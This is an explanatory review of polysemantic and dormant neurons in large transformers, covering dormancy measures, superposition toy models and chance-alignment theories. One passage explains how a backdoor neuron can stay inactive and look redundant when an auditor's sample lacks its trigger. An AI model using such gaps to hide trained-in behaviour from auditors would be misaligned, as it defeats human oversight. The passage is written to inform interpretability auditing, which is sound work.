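# Polysemantic and dormant neurons in large transformer networks: redundant units or hidden features

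## Feed-forward neurons, features and what counts as dormant

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, an attention block carries information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. The feed-forward blocks contain most of the parameters, and their hidden units are the model's neurons.

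Many neurons in neural networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) revisits the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Networks also have many dormant neurons, which activate rarely or only weakly. A dormant neuron might be spare capacity that training never used, or it might hold something the model needs once in ten million words. It is hard to tell which, partly because "inactive" has several meanings and partly because a small activation can have a large effect.

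### How a feed-forward layer works

For each token, the transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every attention and feed-forward block takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries, and each of the 32 feed-forward layers has 14,336 neurons.

In the simplest design a neuron has one set of input weights and one output vector, both as long as the residual stream. The layer takes the dot product of the stream with the input weights, which comes out large when the stream points the same way as the weights. An activation function turns that into a single number, the neuron's activation. The layer then multiplies the output vector by the activation and adds the result to the stream. With x for the stream (after a normalisation step that fixes its scale), w_i for the input weights of neuron i, v_i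 for its output vector and g for the activation function, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the layer as a sum over its neurons:

h_i = g(w_i · x)

FFN(x) = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + … + h_n v_n

A neuron's output vector stays the same on every token, and only its multiplier changes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector (a vector that pushes the model's behaviour in some direction) whose strength depends on context.

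Many early transformers used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the activation function. With a constant b_i, the bias, the activation is

h_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

A ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero for every negative input, so exact zeros are common.

Current models mostly use a gated layer that Noam Shazeer set out in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, list Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models with the variant called SwiGLU. Each neuron now has two sets of input weights, gate_i and up_i, and its activation is a product:

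h_i = SiLU(gate_i · x)(up_i · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU looks like ReLU from a distance, but it is smooth and almost never zero. At z = −1 it gives −0.27, at −5 about −0.03 and at −10 about −0.0005. The product is exactly zero only if one of the two dot products is exactly zero, which rounding aside hardly ever happens. A gated neuron with its gate shut still leaks a little into the stream, and the up term can magnify the leak. Whoever counts inactive neurons in such a model has to choose a threshold, and the count depends on the choice. (Mixture-of-experts models bring back exact zeros by another route. They send each token through a few of many small feed-forward blocks, and the neurons in the other blocks contribute nothing on that token.)

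Gating also lets activations go strongly negative, which is impossible with ReLU. When the gate is open and the up term is below zero, the layer subtracts the neuron's output vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose negative activations promote the token "John", both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. An automated description of what makes the neuron fire does not mention John. A description of the inputs that drive a neuron can miss the effect of its output vector, and vice versa.

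### Why a single neuron might mean something

Most of the interest is in features rather than neurons themselves. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and can use, whether or not any one neuron stands for it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property that humans can understand. They leaned towards defining it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they acknowledged that this is slightly circular.

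The activation function is a good reason to look for features in single neurons. Without it, a layer would only multiply the residual stream by one matrix and then by another. Rotating the hidden values and undoing the rotation in the second matrix would leave the output unchanged, so no axis of the hidden space would be more meaningful than any other. An activation function that acts on each hidden value separately breaks this symmetry, because rotating the values before applying it generally gives a different result from rotating them afterward. The axes, which are the neurons, are therefore special, and Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis. No such function acts on the residual stream entry by entry, so its individual entries are not special in this way.

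Experiments support the argument. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that randomly rotating a trained network's hidden values raised its error about as much as leaving the layers up to that point untrained. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) varied which directions the activation function singled out and traced the alignment of the network's representations to that choice. The most telling result for language models may be from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that could make a verb agree with its subject while everything outside the set stayed at its average value. The set was about 100 times smaller when the units were neuron activations than when they were entries of the layer's output, a difference the paper attributes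 to the privileged basis.

A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't force them to. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts that, as early as 2013, Szegedy and colleagues examined vision models and found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

Elhage and colleagues also treat a feature as a direction in activation space, and the distance along that direction as the feature's strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt searched for that vector deliberately, so the result does not show that ordinary activations behave this way. But it leaves open the possibility that a neuron's weak activations represent something different from its strong ones.

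Researchers use three main tools to find out what neurons do. Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with zero, its average or its value on another input, to measure what depends on that neuron. A sparse autoencoder is a separate model that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active units in a large dictionary. A transcoder is a wide, sparse model that learns to approximate a feed-forward layer's mapping from input to output.

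### Four ways to be inactive

Researchers usually call a neuron dead if it never activates on a given sample of text, so the label depends on the sample as well as the neuron. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toward Transparent AI* that any method that characterises neurons from a dataset is limited by that dataset's diversity. If a neuron doesn't activate on any of a million independently drawn tokens, we can be 95% confident that it activates on fewer than about three tokens in a million. Over a training corpus of ten trillion tokens, that still allows 30 million activations. The true bound is looser, because real tokens come in documents and are far from independent.

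A neuron is rarely active if its firing rate, the share of tokens on which its activation passes a stated threshold, is very low. It can still activate strongly when it fires. For example, we would expect a low firing rate from a neuron that responds only to one obscure programming language.

A low mean activation shows that a neuron is weakly active on average, but not how its activity is spread across tokens. A neuron that reaches 10 on one token in 10,000 and is otherwise zero has a mean activation of 0.001, the same as a neuron that sits at 0.001 on every token. The first looks like a detector for something rare, while the second looks like constant background activity.

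Being near zero on one token is different again. Most neurons in a layer may be close to zero on any given token, but the set changes with the token. Liu and colleagues found that activations in a layer of Qwen3-8B cluster sharply around zero. When they kept only the largest 30% on each token, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested. A neuron dropped on one token may be among the strongest on the next, so this result does not show that 70% of the neurons are spare.

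### The dormancy score

The most common formal measure of dormancy comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to know why agents that play Atari games gradually lose the ability to learn. They scored each neuron by its mean absolute activation over a sample of inputs, divided by the average of that quantity across the layer's H neurons:

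s_i = mean|h_i| / [(1/H) Σ_k mean|h_k|]

A neuron is τ-dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. The paper sets τ to 0 in its first analyses and to 0.025 or 0.1 later. It describes the scores in a layer as summing to 1, but the formula makes them average 1, so a neuron with a score of 0.1 has a tenth of the layer's average activity.

The score measures average activity, so it can't distinguish a neuron that fires strongly on a few inputs from one that is weakly active on all of them. In a layer whose neurons have a mean absolute activation of 0.1, the rare detector and the background hum from the earlier example both score 0.01 and count as dormant at τ = 0.025. The score can also miss uninformative units. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that a unit stuck near the top of its range is not dormant by this definition, since its activation is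 high. Such a unit carries almost no information about the input because its value barely changes.

Later work in reinforcement learning also questions whether activation size is the right thing to measure. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) argues that in newer architectures it often fails to reflect a neuron's potential to learn. In *PRIME*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2026) studied a small network that steers simulated drones. In one layer, about 45% of the neurons were dormant by activation, but only about 17% received negligible gradients, the signals by which training adjusts weights, so training was still changing many of the neurons that looked idle. The three drones share one network, and in the layers that choose their actions, 5 to 18% of neurons were dormant on one drone's observations but not on another's.

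These networks are tiny compared with language models, and their designers worry about losing capacity for further learning. Still, in language models too, what counts as dormant should depend on whose inputs one samples, since this dependence isn't specific to drones.

### Weak activations are not always weak effects

All the measures so far are based on the activation h_i. But a neuron adds h_i times its output vector to the residual stream, and output vectors differ in length. A neuron with an activation of 0.05 and an output vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 1.0, while one with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.4 adds a vector of length 0.8. The second neuron's activation is forty times as large, but it changes the stream less.

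The scale of an activation is partly arbitrary. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by c and dividing its output vector by c leaves the layer's function unchanged. In *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) work out which activation functions permit this kind of rescaling. In a gated layer, one can rescale the up weights instead, because the activation is proportional to up_i · x. With c = 20, the neuron with activation 0.05 and output length 20 becomes one with activation 1 and output length 1, which raises its dormancy score without changing the model's text. Rescaling preserves exact zeros but can change a firing rate measured with a fixed threshold above zero.

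The result from Liu and colleagues suggests that output length matters less in trained models than it might. They ranked neurons by activation size alone and could still drop most of them on each token with little loss in average prediction quality, which would be surprising if long output vectors routinely made up for small activations. There could still be a minority of exceptions. Multiplying activation by output length gives a better measure of what a neuron adds, but not of its effect, because later layers may be insensitive or very sensitive to the vector's direction. Measuring that effect requires an intervention such as ablation.

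### Three explanations and what depends on them

Explanations of polysemantic and dormant neurons fall into three groups. According to the superposition account, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, so each neuron serves several features and may stay inactive until one of its rare features appears. According to the redundancy account, training leaves behind neurons whose removal does not affect performance, because they do nothing or because other neurons do the same work. According to the distributed-coding account, a pattern over many neurons carries each feature, so a single neuron need not have a meaning of its own, and a weak activation can contribute to the pattern. These accounts are not mutually exclusive. Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as closely related to distributed codes, and one layer could contain all three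 kinds of neuron.

Pruning a model can remove useless neurons or rare knowledge, and the usual test, average loss, is poor at showing which has happened. Suppose a neuron supports a feature that occurs on one token in a million, and removing it raises the model's loss on those tokens by 5, a very large increase. The average loss rises by only 0.000005, too little to notice in an ordinary evaluation. A developer could prune thousands of such neurons before the average moved noticeably.

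An auditor who searches a model for hidden behaviour faces a similar problem. The usual way to interpret a neuron is to collect the passages that activate it most strongly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this method with its finding that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons help auditors find behaviours that someone has trained into a model, including backdoors, which stay inactive until a trigger appears in the input. But the auditor's sample may not contain the text that activates a neuron most strongly. If a neuron responds to a trigger missing from the sample, its top passages will be noise and it will look redundant. If the behaviour depends on many small activations at once, the auditor may examine every neuron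 involved and still miss it.

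## Superposition in theory and in toy models

One difficulty for the superposition account is that features that share neurons should interfere with each other, and a layer that distorts its features seems worse than one that represents fewer of them cleanly. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when the benefit of sharing outweighs the interference. The model is small enough for them to work out what every weight does, which nobody can do for a language model.

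### The toy model

The input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model has to squeeze the list into a shorter vector h with only m entries and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. To read feature i back, the model takes the dot product of h with that same direction, adds a bias b_i and applies ReLU. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance I_i:

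L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The importance represents how much the feature would improve a real network's predictions. For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained a version without the ReLU.

In one experiment, the model had five features of differing importance and two dimensions. When the features were dense, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, it represented four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the model represented only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

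### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case can be done by hand, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, work through it. There are two independent features, A and B, each either on (1) or off (0), and a single number h to store them in. The code represents A as +1 and B as −1, so h = A − B. The readout takes ReLU(h) as its estimate of A and ReLU(−h) as its estimate of B. If each feature is on 1% of the time, there are four cases:

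| A | B | h | Estimates of A and B | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 98.01% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.99% |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0.99% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.01% |

The readout fails only when both features are on, which happens once in 10,000 inputs. The two features then cancel, and the input looks the same as one with neither feature on. If each feature is on with probability p, the readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of that feature's variance. This fraction is about 99% here and approaches 100% as the features get rarer.

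A linear readout does much worse. If its estimate of A is high when h is 1, its estimate must be negative when h is −1, although the right answer there is zero. The best linear readout explains exactly half of A's variance, however rare the features are. A linear probe (a linear readout trained to detect a chosen feature in a network) would therefore get a mediocre score for A even though the code stores A almost perfectly.

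If the model instead uses h only for A and always outputs zero for B, its average squared error is p, or 0.01. This is fifty times the shared code's error of 2p², or 0.0002. The two errors are equal when each feature is on half the time, or a third of the time if the model outputs B's average instead of zero.

### Why sparse features come to share

With more features and dimensions, the same two forces are at work. For the version without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier analysis of linear networks to show that the loss behaves like

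Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features. The second measures interference. When feature i is active, it adds W_i · W_j times its value to the readout for feature j, even if j is absent. In a linear model, the interference from an extra feature increases the loss by at least as much as representing that feature reduces it, so sharing dimensions never lowers the total loss.

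The ReLU changes the second sum. On inputs where a single feature is active at full strength, the loss becomes

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(|W_i|² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

If two feature directions point away from each other, W_i · W_j is negative and the ReLU clips the resulting interference to zero, so the first features to share a dimension form opposite pairs. A slightly negative bias also removes interference from small positive overlaps, but it shrinks the true signal a little.

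The remaining interference occurs only when features are active together, which is rare when features are sparse. The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to p, the probability that it is active, but two given features are active together with probability p². Halving p therefore halves the benefit and quarters the harm from interference, so when p is small enough, the benefit of superposition exceeds the harm.

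Superposition limits how many features can be active at once. Three features whose directions lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other can each be recovered perfectly when active alone, but they sum to zero when all three are equally active. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove more general results for n features, each either on or off, in d dimensions. If features switch on at random and their directions are well spread, the ReLU readout very probably identifies exactly the active ones as long as the average number active is at most of order d/log n. A guarantee for every possible combination covers only about √d active features. For a million features in a vector as long as Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, the two bounds would be roughly 300 and 64 active features, ignoring constant factors.

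### The phase diagram

To separate the effects of sparsity and importance, Elhage and colleagues went back to two features in one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the share of inputs on which each feature is active, from 100% down to 1%, and trained ten models for each combination.

When features were dense, the model gave the dimension to the second feature if it was clearly the more important one and ignored it if it was clearly the less important. When features were sparse, the two shared the dimension as an opposite pair, and the sparser they were, the wider the range of relative importance over which this happened. The boundaries between these three outcomes were sharp. Elhage and colleagues also calculated the loss of each arrangement directly and found that the curves cross, so the best solution jumps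 from one arrangement to another, which they call a phase change.

The on/off example shows roughly where the boundaries come from. Let A and B have importances I_A and I_B and be on with probabilities p_A and p_B. Sharing costs p_A p_B (I_A + I_B), while ignoring B costs p_B I_B. Sharing is therefore better than ignoring B when

p_A < I_B / (I_A + I_B)

The frequency of B has cancelled out, so whether B is worth squeezing in next to A depends on how rare A is and how important B is relative to A. If B is a tenth as important as A, squeezing it in is worthwhile only when A is on for fewer than one input in eleven.

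Dense features can also be mixed together. Shi and colleagues point to Tom McGrath's exact calculation for a version of the model without biases. When both features are common and important, both weights can settle near 0.71, and the model no longer distinguishes the features.

### From dimensions to neurons

None of this involves neurons yet, because h has no activation function and so, like the residual stream, no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second version with a ReLU on each hidden value, using ten features of steadily falling importance and five neurons. These are the best solutions they found:

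| Share of inputs on which each feature is active | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Every neuron is monosemantic |
| 20–50% | The three most important features have a neuron each, and two neurons share the next three |
| About 15% | Two neurons are monosemantic, and three share five features |
| About 12% | One neuron is monosemantic, and four share six features |
| 5–8% | All five neurons are polysemantic and represent eight features |
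| 4% or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons |

A single layer can therefore contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, with the important features having dedicated neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so the last row has one pair for each feature. At that point no neuron represents a feature on its own, and superposition has become a distributed code.

I would be wary of the exact percentages, because each row shows the best of 1,000 trained models and the hidden ReLU isn't useful for this task. Elhage and colleagues report that the model bypasses the ReLU whenever possible, for example through biases high enough to make the neurons behave linearly.

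### Feature capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned these observations into a more general account. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2, each feature in the triangle 2/3 and each feature in the pentagon 2/5. Elhage and colleagues found that trained features clustered at these fractions in the toy model without hidden ReLUs. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Spectral Superposition* that once features in the toy model use up all the available capacity, they must fall into separate groups of this kind, where features interfere only with others in their own group.

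The features' capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so a network has a fixed total to divide among them. At the optimum, a small increase in capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets no capacity if even its first small increase would reduce the loss by less than this amount, and it gets a whole dimension if an increase would still reduce the loss by more than this amount at a capacity of 1.

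Scherlis and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs and whose target is a weighted sum of squared features. The solution depends on the features' kurtosis k, which is the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x². It is high when most of a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. If k is 3 or less, nothing shares and the most important features take all the dimensions. Above 3, with λ for the going rate and v_i for importance:

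- the network ignores feature i if v_i < 2λ/(k − 1)
- feature i gets a full dimension if v_i > λ
- feature i shares if v_i lies between the two.

If a feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, with values uniform between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise, its kurtosis is 9/(5p). This exceeds 3 when p is below 60%. When p is 1%, the kurtosis is 180, and features share dimensions across a ninetyfold range of importance. The model also rescales every feature to have the same variance, so v_i already reflects both how often a feature occurs and how large its effect is. A rare feature therefore gets its own dimension only if its effect is very large when it occurs.

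In this model, a feature with a full dimension does not necessarily get its own neuron. The output is a sum of squared neuron inputs, which stays the same under rotation, so the loss is the same whether the feature sits on one neuron or is spread over several. Other activation functions do favor aligning features with neurons. Scherlis and colleagues trained small networks with several such functions and found that their phase diagram still predicted which features share dimensions, but it is safer to read the theory as giving a feature its own dimension rather than its own neuron.

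### Storing features and computing with them

A feed-forward layer computes new features from old ones, which is harder than storing them. In principle, a layer can store an enormous number of sparse features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a layer can compute far fewer features than it can store.

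Their main task takes on/off input features, of which very few are on at once, and asks for a list of m′ outputs. Each output is the AND of two inputs, such as "this text is French" and "this text is about cooking". The proof counts possibilities. A network design that can carry out any task in a family needs enough information in its parameters to specify which one, and the same m′ outputs can come in m′! different orders. That alone takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. A layer with n neurons and n × n weights of fixed precision holds on the order of n² bits, so

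n ≥ c √(m′ log m′) for some constant c

A network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. This bound holds even if the network makes mistakes on a minority of the relevant inputs.

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit. In the simplest version, each output gets its own random set of neurons. Both of its inputs add 1 to every neuron in the set, and a bias of −1 keeps those neurons inactive unless both inputs are on. Sets for different outputs overlap, so inputs that belong to different outputs sometimes activate a neuron together. The next step averages over the whole set, which dilutes these stray activations, and a threshold removes what is left.

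For the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the limit of n²/log₂ n is about 15 million features, or roughly a thousand per neuron, if we ignore the constants. The limit applies to designs that must be able to handle every task in the family, and Shi and colleagues stress that one particular task may need far fewer neurons. Results of this kind can also be uninformative at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues describe a construction for computing all pairwise ANDs in which the number of neurons grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, but a million inputs would still require 25 billion neurons.

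### The dispute over compressed computation

Constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A prominent attempt to show that it does went wrong. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The obvious strategy is to give 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest, which yields an average error of 0.083 per feature. The trained network had a lower error, so its 50 neurons appeared to be computing all 100 ReLUs.

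Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the network's residual connection, which carried the inputs to the output through random directions that overlapped slightly. This is equivalent to training a plain layer on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M mixes a little of each input into the targets for the others. The better score came from the Mx part. The advantage vanished when M was set to zero, and a network trained with the mixing fell back to the obvious strategy's score as soon as it was trained further on clean targets.

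Shi and colleagues note that these results come from single training runs without error bars, and Bhagat and colleagues don't claim to have fully explained what the network does. Still, the original claim seems hard to reconcile with the results of the test with clean targets.

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) then removed the residual connection and changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. (Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.) Under a squared loss, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as a hundred errors of 0.1. Under a fourth-power loss, it adds a hundred times as much as those smaller errors combined, so training strongly favors handling every feature passably and none terribly.

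With the squared loss, their network learned half of the 100 features perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well. So did networks trained with every other exponent above 2 that they tried, the lowest of which was 2.5. The best strategy they considered that doesn't share neurons had 26 times the fourth-power loss of the trained network.

They also explained how the network works. Each feature has a codeword, a set of 5 to 7 neurons that fire when the feature is present, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When they moved the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another feature's codeword, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. The drawback of sharing neurons is that the network's outputs are only about 81% as large as they should be, which reduces leakage into inactive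 features.

I find this convincing for the network in question. Results from other small networks support the same conclusion, though the networks don't all learn the same kind of code. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a small ReLU network to pick out a few tokens from a large vocabulary, and the network also gave each token a sparse on/off code. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found that small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent had overlapping sets of neurons like those in Adler and Shavit's construction. But in *Compressed Computation* (2025), a network trained to compute every pairwise AND learned a dense circuit unlike the sparse constructions from theory.

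So training can produce computation in superposition, but whether it does depends on a detail as small as the exponent in the loss. Language models are trained with a different loss, the negative log of the probability they give to the correct token, and it isn't obvious which of the other two losses it resembles in this respect.

### What superposition predicts for dormant neurons

Features that share neurons interfere with each other more when they are often active on the same token. Two independent features that are each active on 10% of tokens are both active on one token in 100. If each is active on one token in 10,000, they are both active on one in 100 million. We should therefore expect rare features to share neurons more than common, important features do. Interference is lowest between features that never occur together, such as those for an obscure programming language and medieval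 heraldry. That would explain why the concepts in a polysemantic neuron are so often unrelated.

A neuron shared by several features fires more often than any one of them is active. If r independent features share a neuron, each active with a small probability q, the neuron fires on a fraction of about rq of inputs. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, each feature is positive on 1% of inputs, so a neuron with eleven features should respond strongly on about 10%. A neuron can therefore be dormant under superposition only if all of its features are rare, since one common feature would make it fire often. Given enough text, a dormant neuron of this kind should respond strongly to several unrelated rare things.

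Even a feature that is easy to store may still be left out. Elhage and colleagues took the pentagon of five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, and made one of them rarer. At first the others moved closer to it and left it less space. Past a certain point the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the model no longer represented the fifth feature. Representing a rare feature does little to reduce the average loss, so the model drops it first when features compete for space. Superposition is a reason to expect rare features in quiet neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that the model has kept any particular one.

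Truly dead neurons are hard to explain on this account. Scherlis and colleagues assume that extra capacity always helps, in which case the best solution uses all of it. A neuron that never fires contributes nothing, so a network short of neurons should use it. If a layer of a language model has many neurons that are silent on every input, either the model isn't short of neurons in that layer or training failed to find the best solution.

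Weak activations can simply be a by-product of features sharing neurons. In Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network, a feature's input weights are about 0.34 for neurons in its codeword and about −0.02 for the others. Inputs can be negative in this task, and a negative input multiplied by −0.02 gives a small positive value. About 44 of the 50 neurons then become weakly active, although the correct output is zero. A firing threshold of 0.05 would hide this activity.

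Ablation could be misleading in the same network. Each neuron carries roughly a fifth of the signal for about eleven features. Removing one neuron should weaken all eleven without eliminating any, so an experimenter who checked only whether each feature was still detectable might conclude that the neuron was redundant.

### The gap between toy models and language models

In all these models, researchers chose the features in advance, made them sparse and mostly independent, and supplied more of them than there are dimensions. Under those conditions, a model performs better when features share dimensions. We can't use these models to determine whether the conditions hold in a language model, where nobody has a list of the features and many of them are correlated. Nor can we use them to infer why a given neuron is polysemantic, since chance alignment early in training or a simple rotation of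 the features can make it so without any shortage of neurons. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

The toy models also have only one layer of at most a few hundred neurons, and they rely on ReLU to clip interference to exactly zero. The gated neurons in current language models clip less cleanly and can take large negative values, so the tradeoff between benefit and interference might be different. The toy models must also reproduce every feature, while a language model gains nothing from representing a feature that doesn't help it predict text.

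Shi and colleagues review one attempt to connect a toy model to real language models. The toy model predicts that when a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, its loss falls in inverse proportion to its width. Open-weight language models show a similar pattern, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 compared with the predicted 1. The comparison treats whole tokens as features and examines the final layer that turns the residual stream into predictions, so it provides little evidence about feed-forward neurons.

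Finding a computed feature in a language model's activations wouldn't show that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs from suitable random, untrained one-layer networks. Showing that a model uses such a feature requires an intervention such as ablation.

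## Theories in which neurons mix concepts without a shortage of neurons

On the superposition account, neurons respond to several features because the layer has more features than neurons. But polysemantic neurons can also occur in a layer with enough neurons for every feature. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists two alternative explanations. Feature directions may not align with the neuron axes, or noise during training may lead the network to spread each feature over several neurons. Neurons may also come to mix features by chance at the start of training. Some of these explanations allow polysemantic and completely unused neurons to exist in the same layer, so they matter for dormant neurons too.

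### Chance alignment

A network starts with random weights, so some neurons respond slightly to a useful feature by chance, and training amplifies that response. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argue that one neuron may happen to start with the strongest response to each of two unrelated features and end up representing both, even when other neurons are unused. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the same work, gives dogs and airplanes as an example and describes a small model in which this happens.

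The model resembles the toy model of superposition, but it has at least as many hidden neurons as features, so every feature could have its own. It has no biases, and training presents one feature at a time. The other addition is L1 regularisation, a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the activations. With W_i for the list of weights that connect feature i to the neurons, the loss is

L = Σ_i [ (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j)² + λ Σ_k |W_ik| ]

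As in the toy model, the first two terms push W_i towards length 1 and penalise interference. The third is the regularisation, with strength λ. Leaving out interference and a constant factor, the size of each nonzero weight changes at the rate

(1 − |W_i|²)|W_ik| − λ

Each weight grows in proportion to its current size, but the penalty takes the same amount off every weight. Weights above λ/(1 − |W_i|²) therefore grow while smaller ones shrink. If λ is 0.01 and |W_i|² is 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.02 and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As W_i gets closer to length 1, the threshold rises and larger and larger weights shrink to zero, until the feature depends on a single neuron. This takes a training time of about 1/λ.

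The surviving neuron is usually the one that had the largest weight at the start. By symmetry, two features have the same best neuron with probability 1/m, where m is the number of neurons. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n features, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1)/(2m)

If 100 features are assigned at random to 1,000 neurons, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs will collide on average. The chance that no two features collide is below 1%. The arithmetic is the same as in the birthday problem, where a shared birthday is more likely than not among just 23 people.

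About half of collisions produce a polysemantic neuron. If both features have weights of the same sign on the neuron, they interfere with each other, and the neuron generally stops representing the feature with the smaller weight. If the signs are opposite, the features form an opposite pair like those in the toy model and can share the neuron without interference. That gives n(n − 1)/(4m) polysemantic neurons, or between two and three in the example. *Incidental polysemanticity* tested the prediction with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The results followed the approximate formula n²/(4m), which falls from 64 shared neurons to 4 over that range.

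At the end of training, each of the 100 features has a weight on just one neuron, so at least 900 of the 1,000 neurons are dead. A couple of the others are still polysemantic, and training does not separate the features they share, because there is no error to correct. A layer can therefore have polysemantic neurons even when it has many dead ones, which is hard to explain by superposition.

Adding neurons is also much less effective against these collisions than it would be against superposition. One neuron per feature is enough to make superposition unnecessary, but collisions remain likely until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. If a layer had 14,336 features, one for each neuron in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it would need about 100 million neurons to bring the expected number of collisions down to one. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests but does not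 demonstrate a method that needs far fewer neurons, which is to duplicate a shared neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training, in the hope that each copy takes over one of the features.

The model's training data make it unusually easy for features to share a neuron. A commenter on the report pointed out that two features never appear together in the data, so a shared neuron never has to represent both at once. The commenter predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, probably to zero, if features switched on independently and often enough. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features very rarely occur together in practice, which seems right for language, but that the effect of co-occurrence should still be tested.

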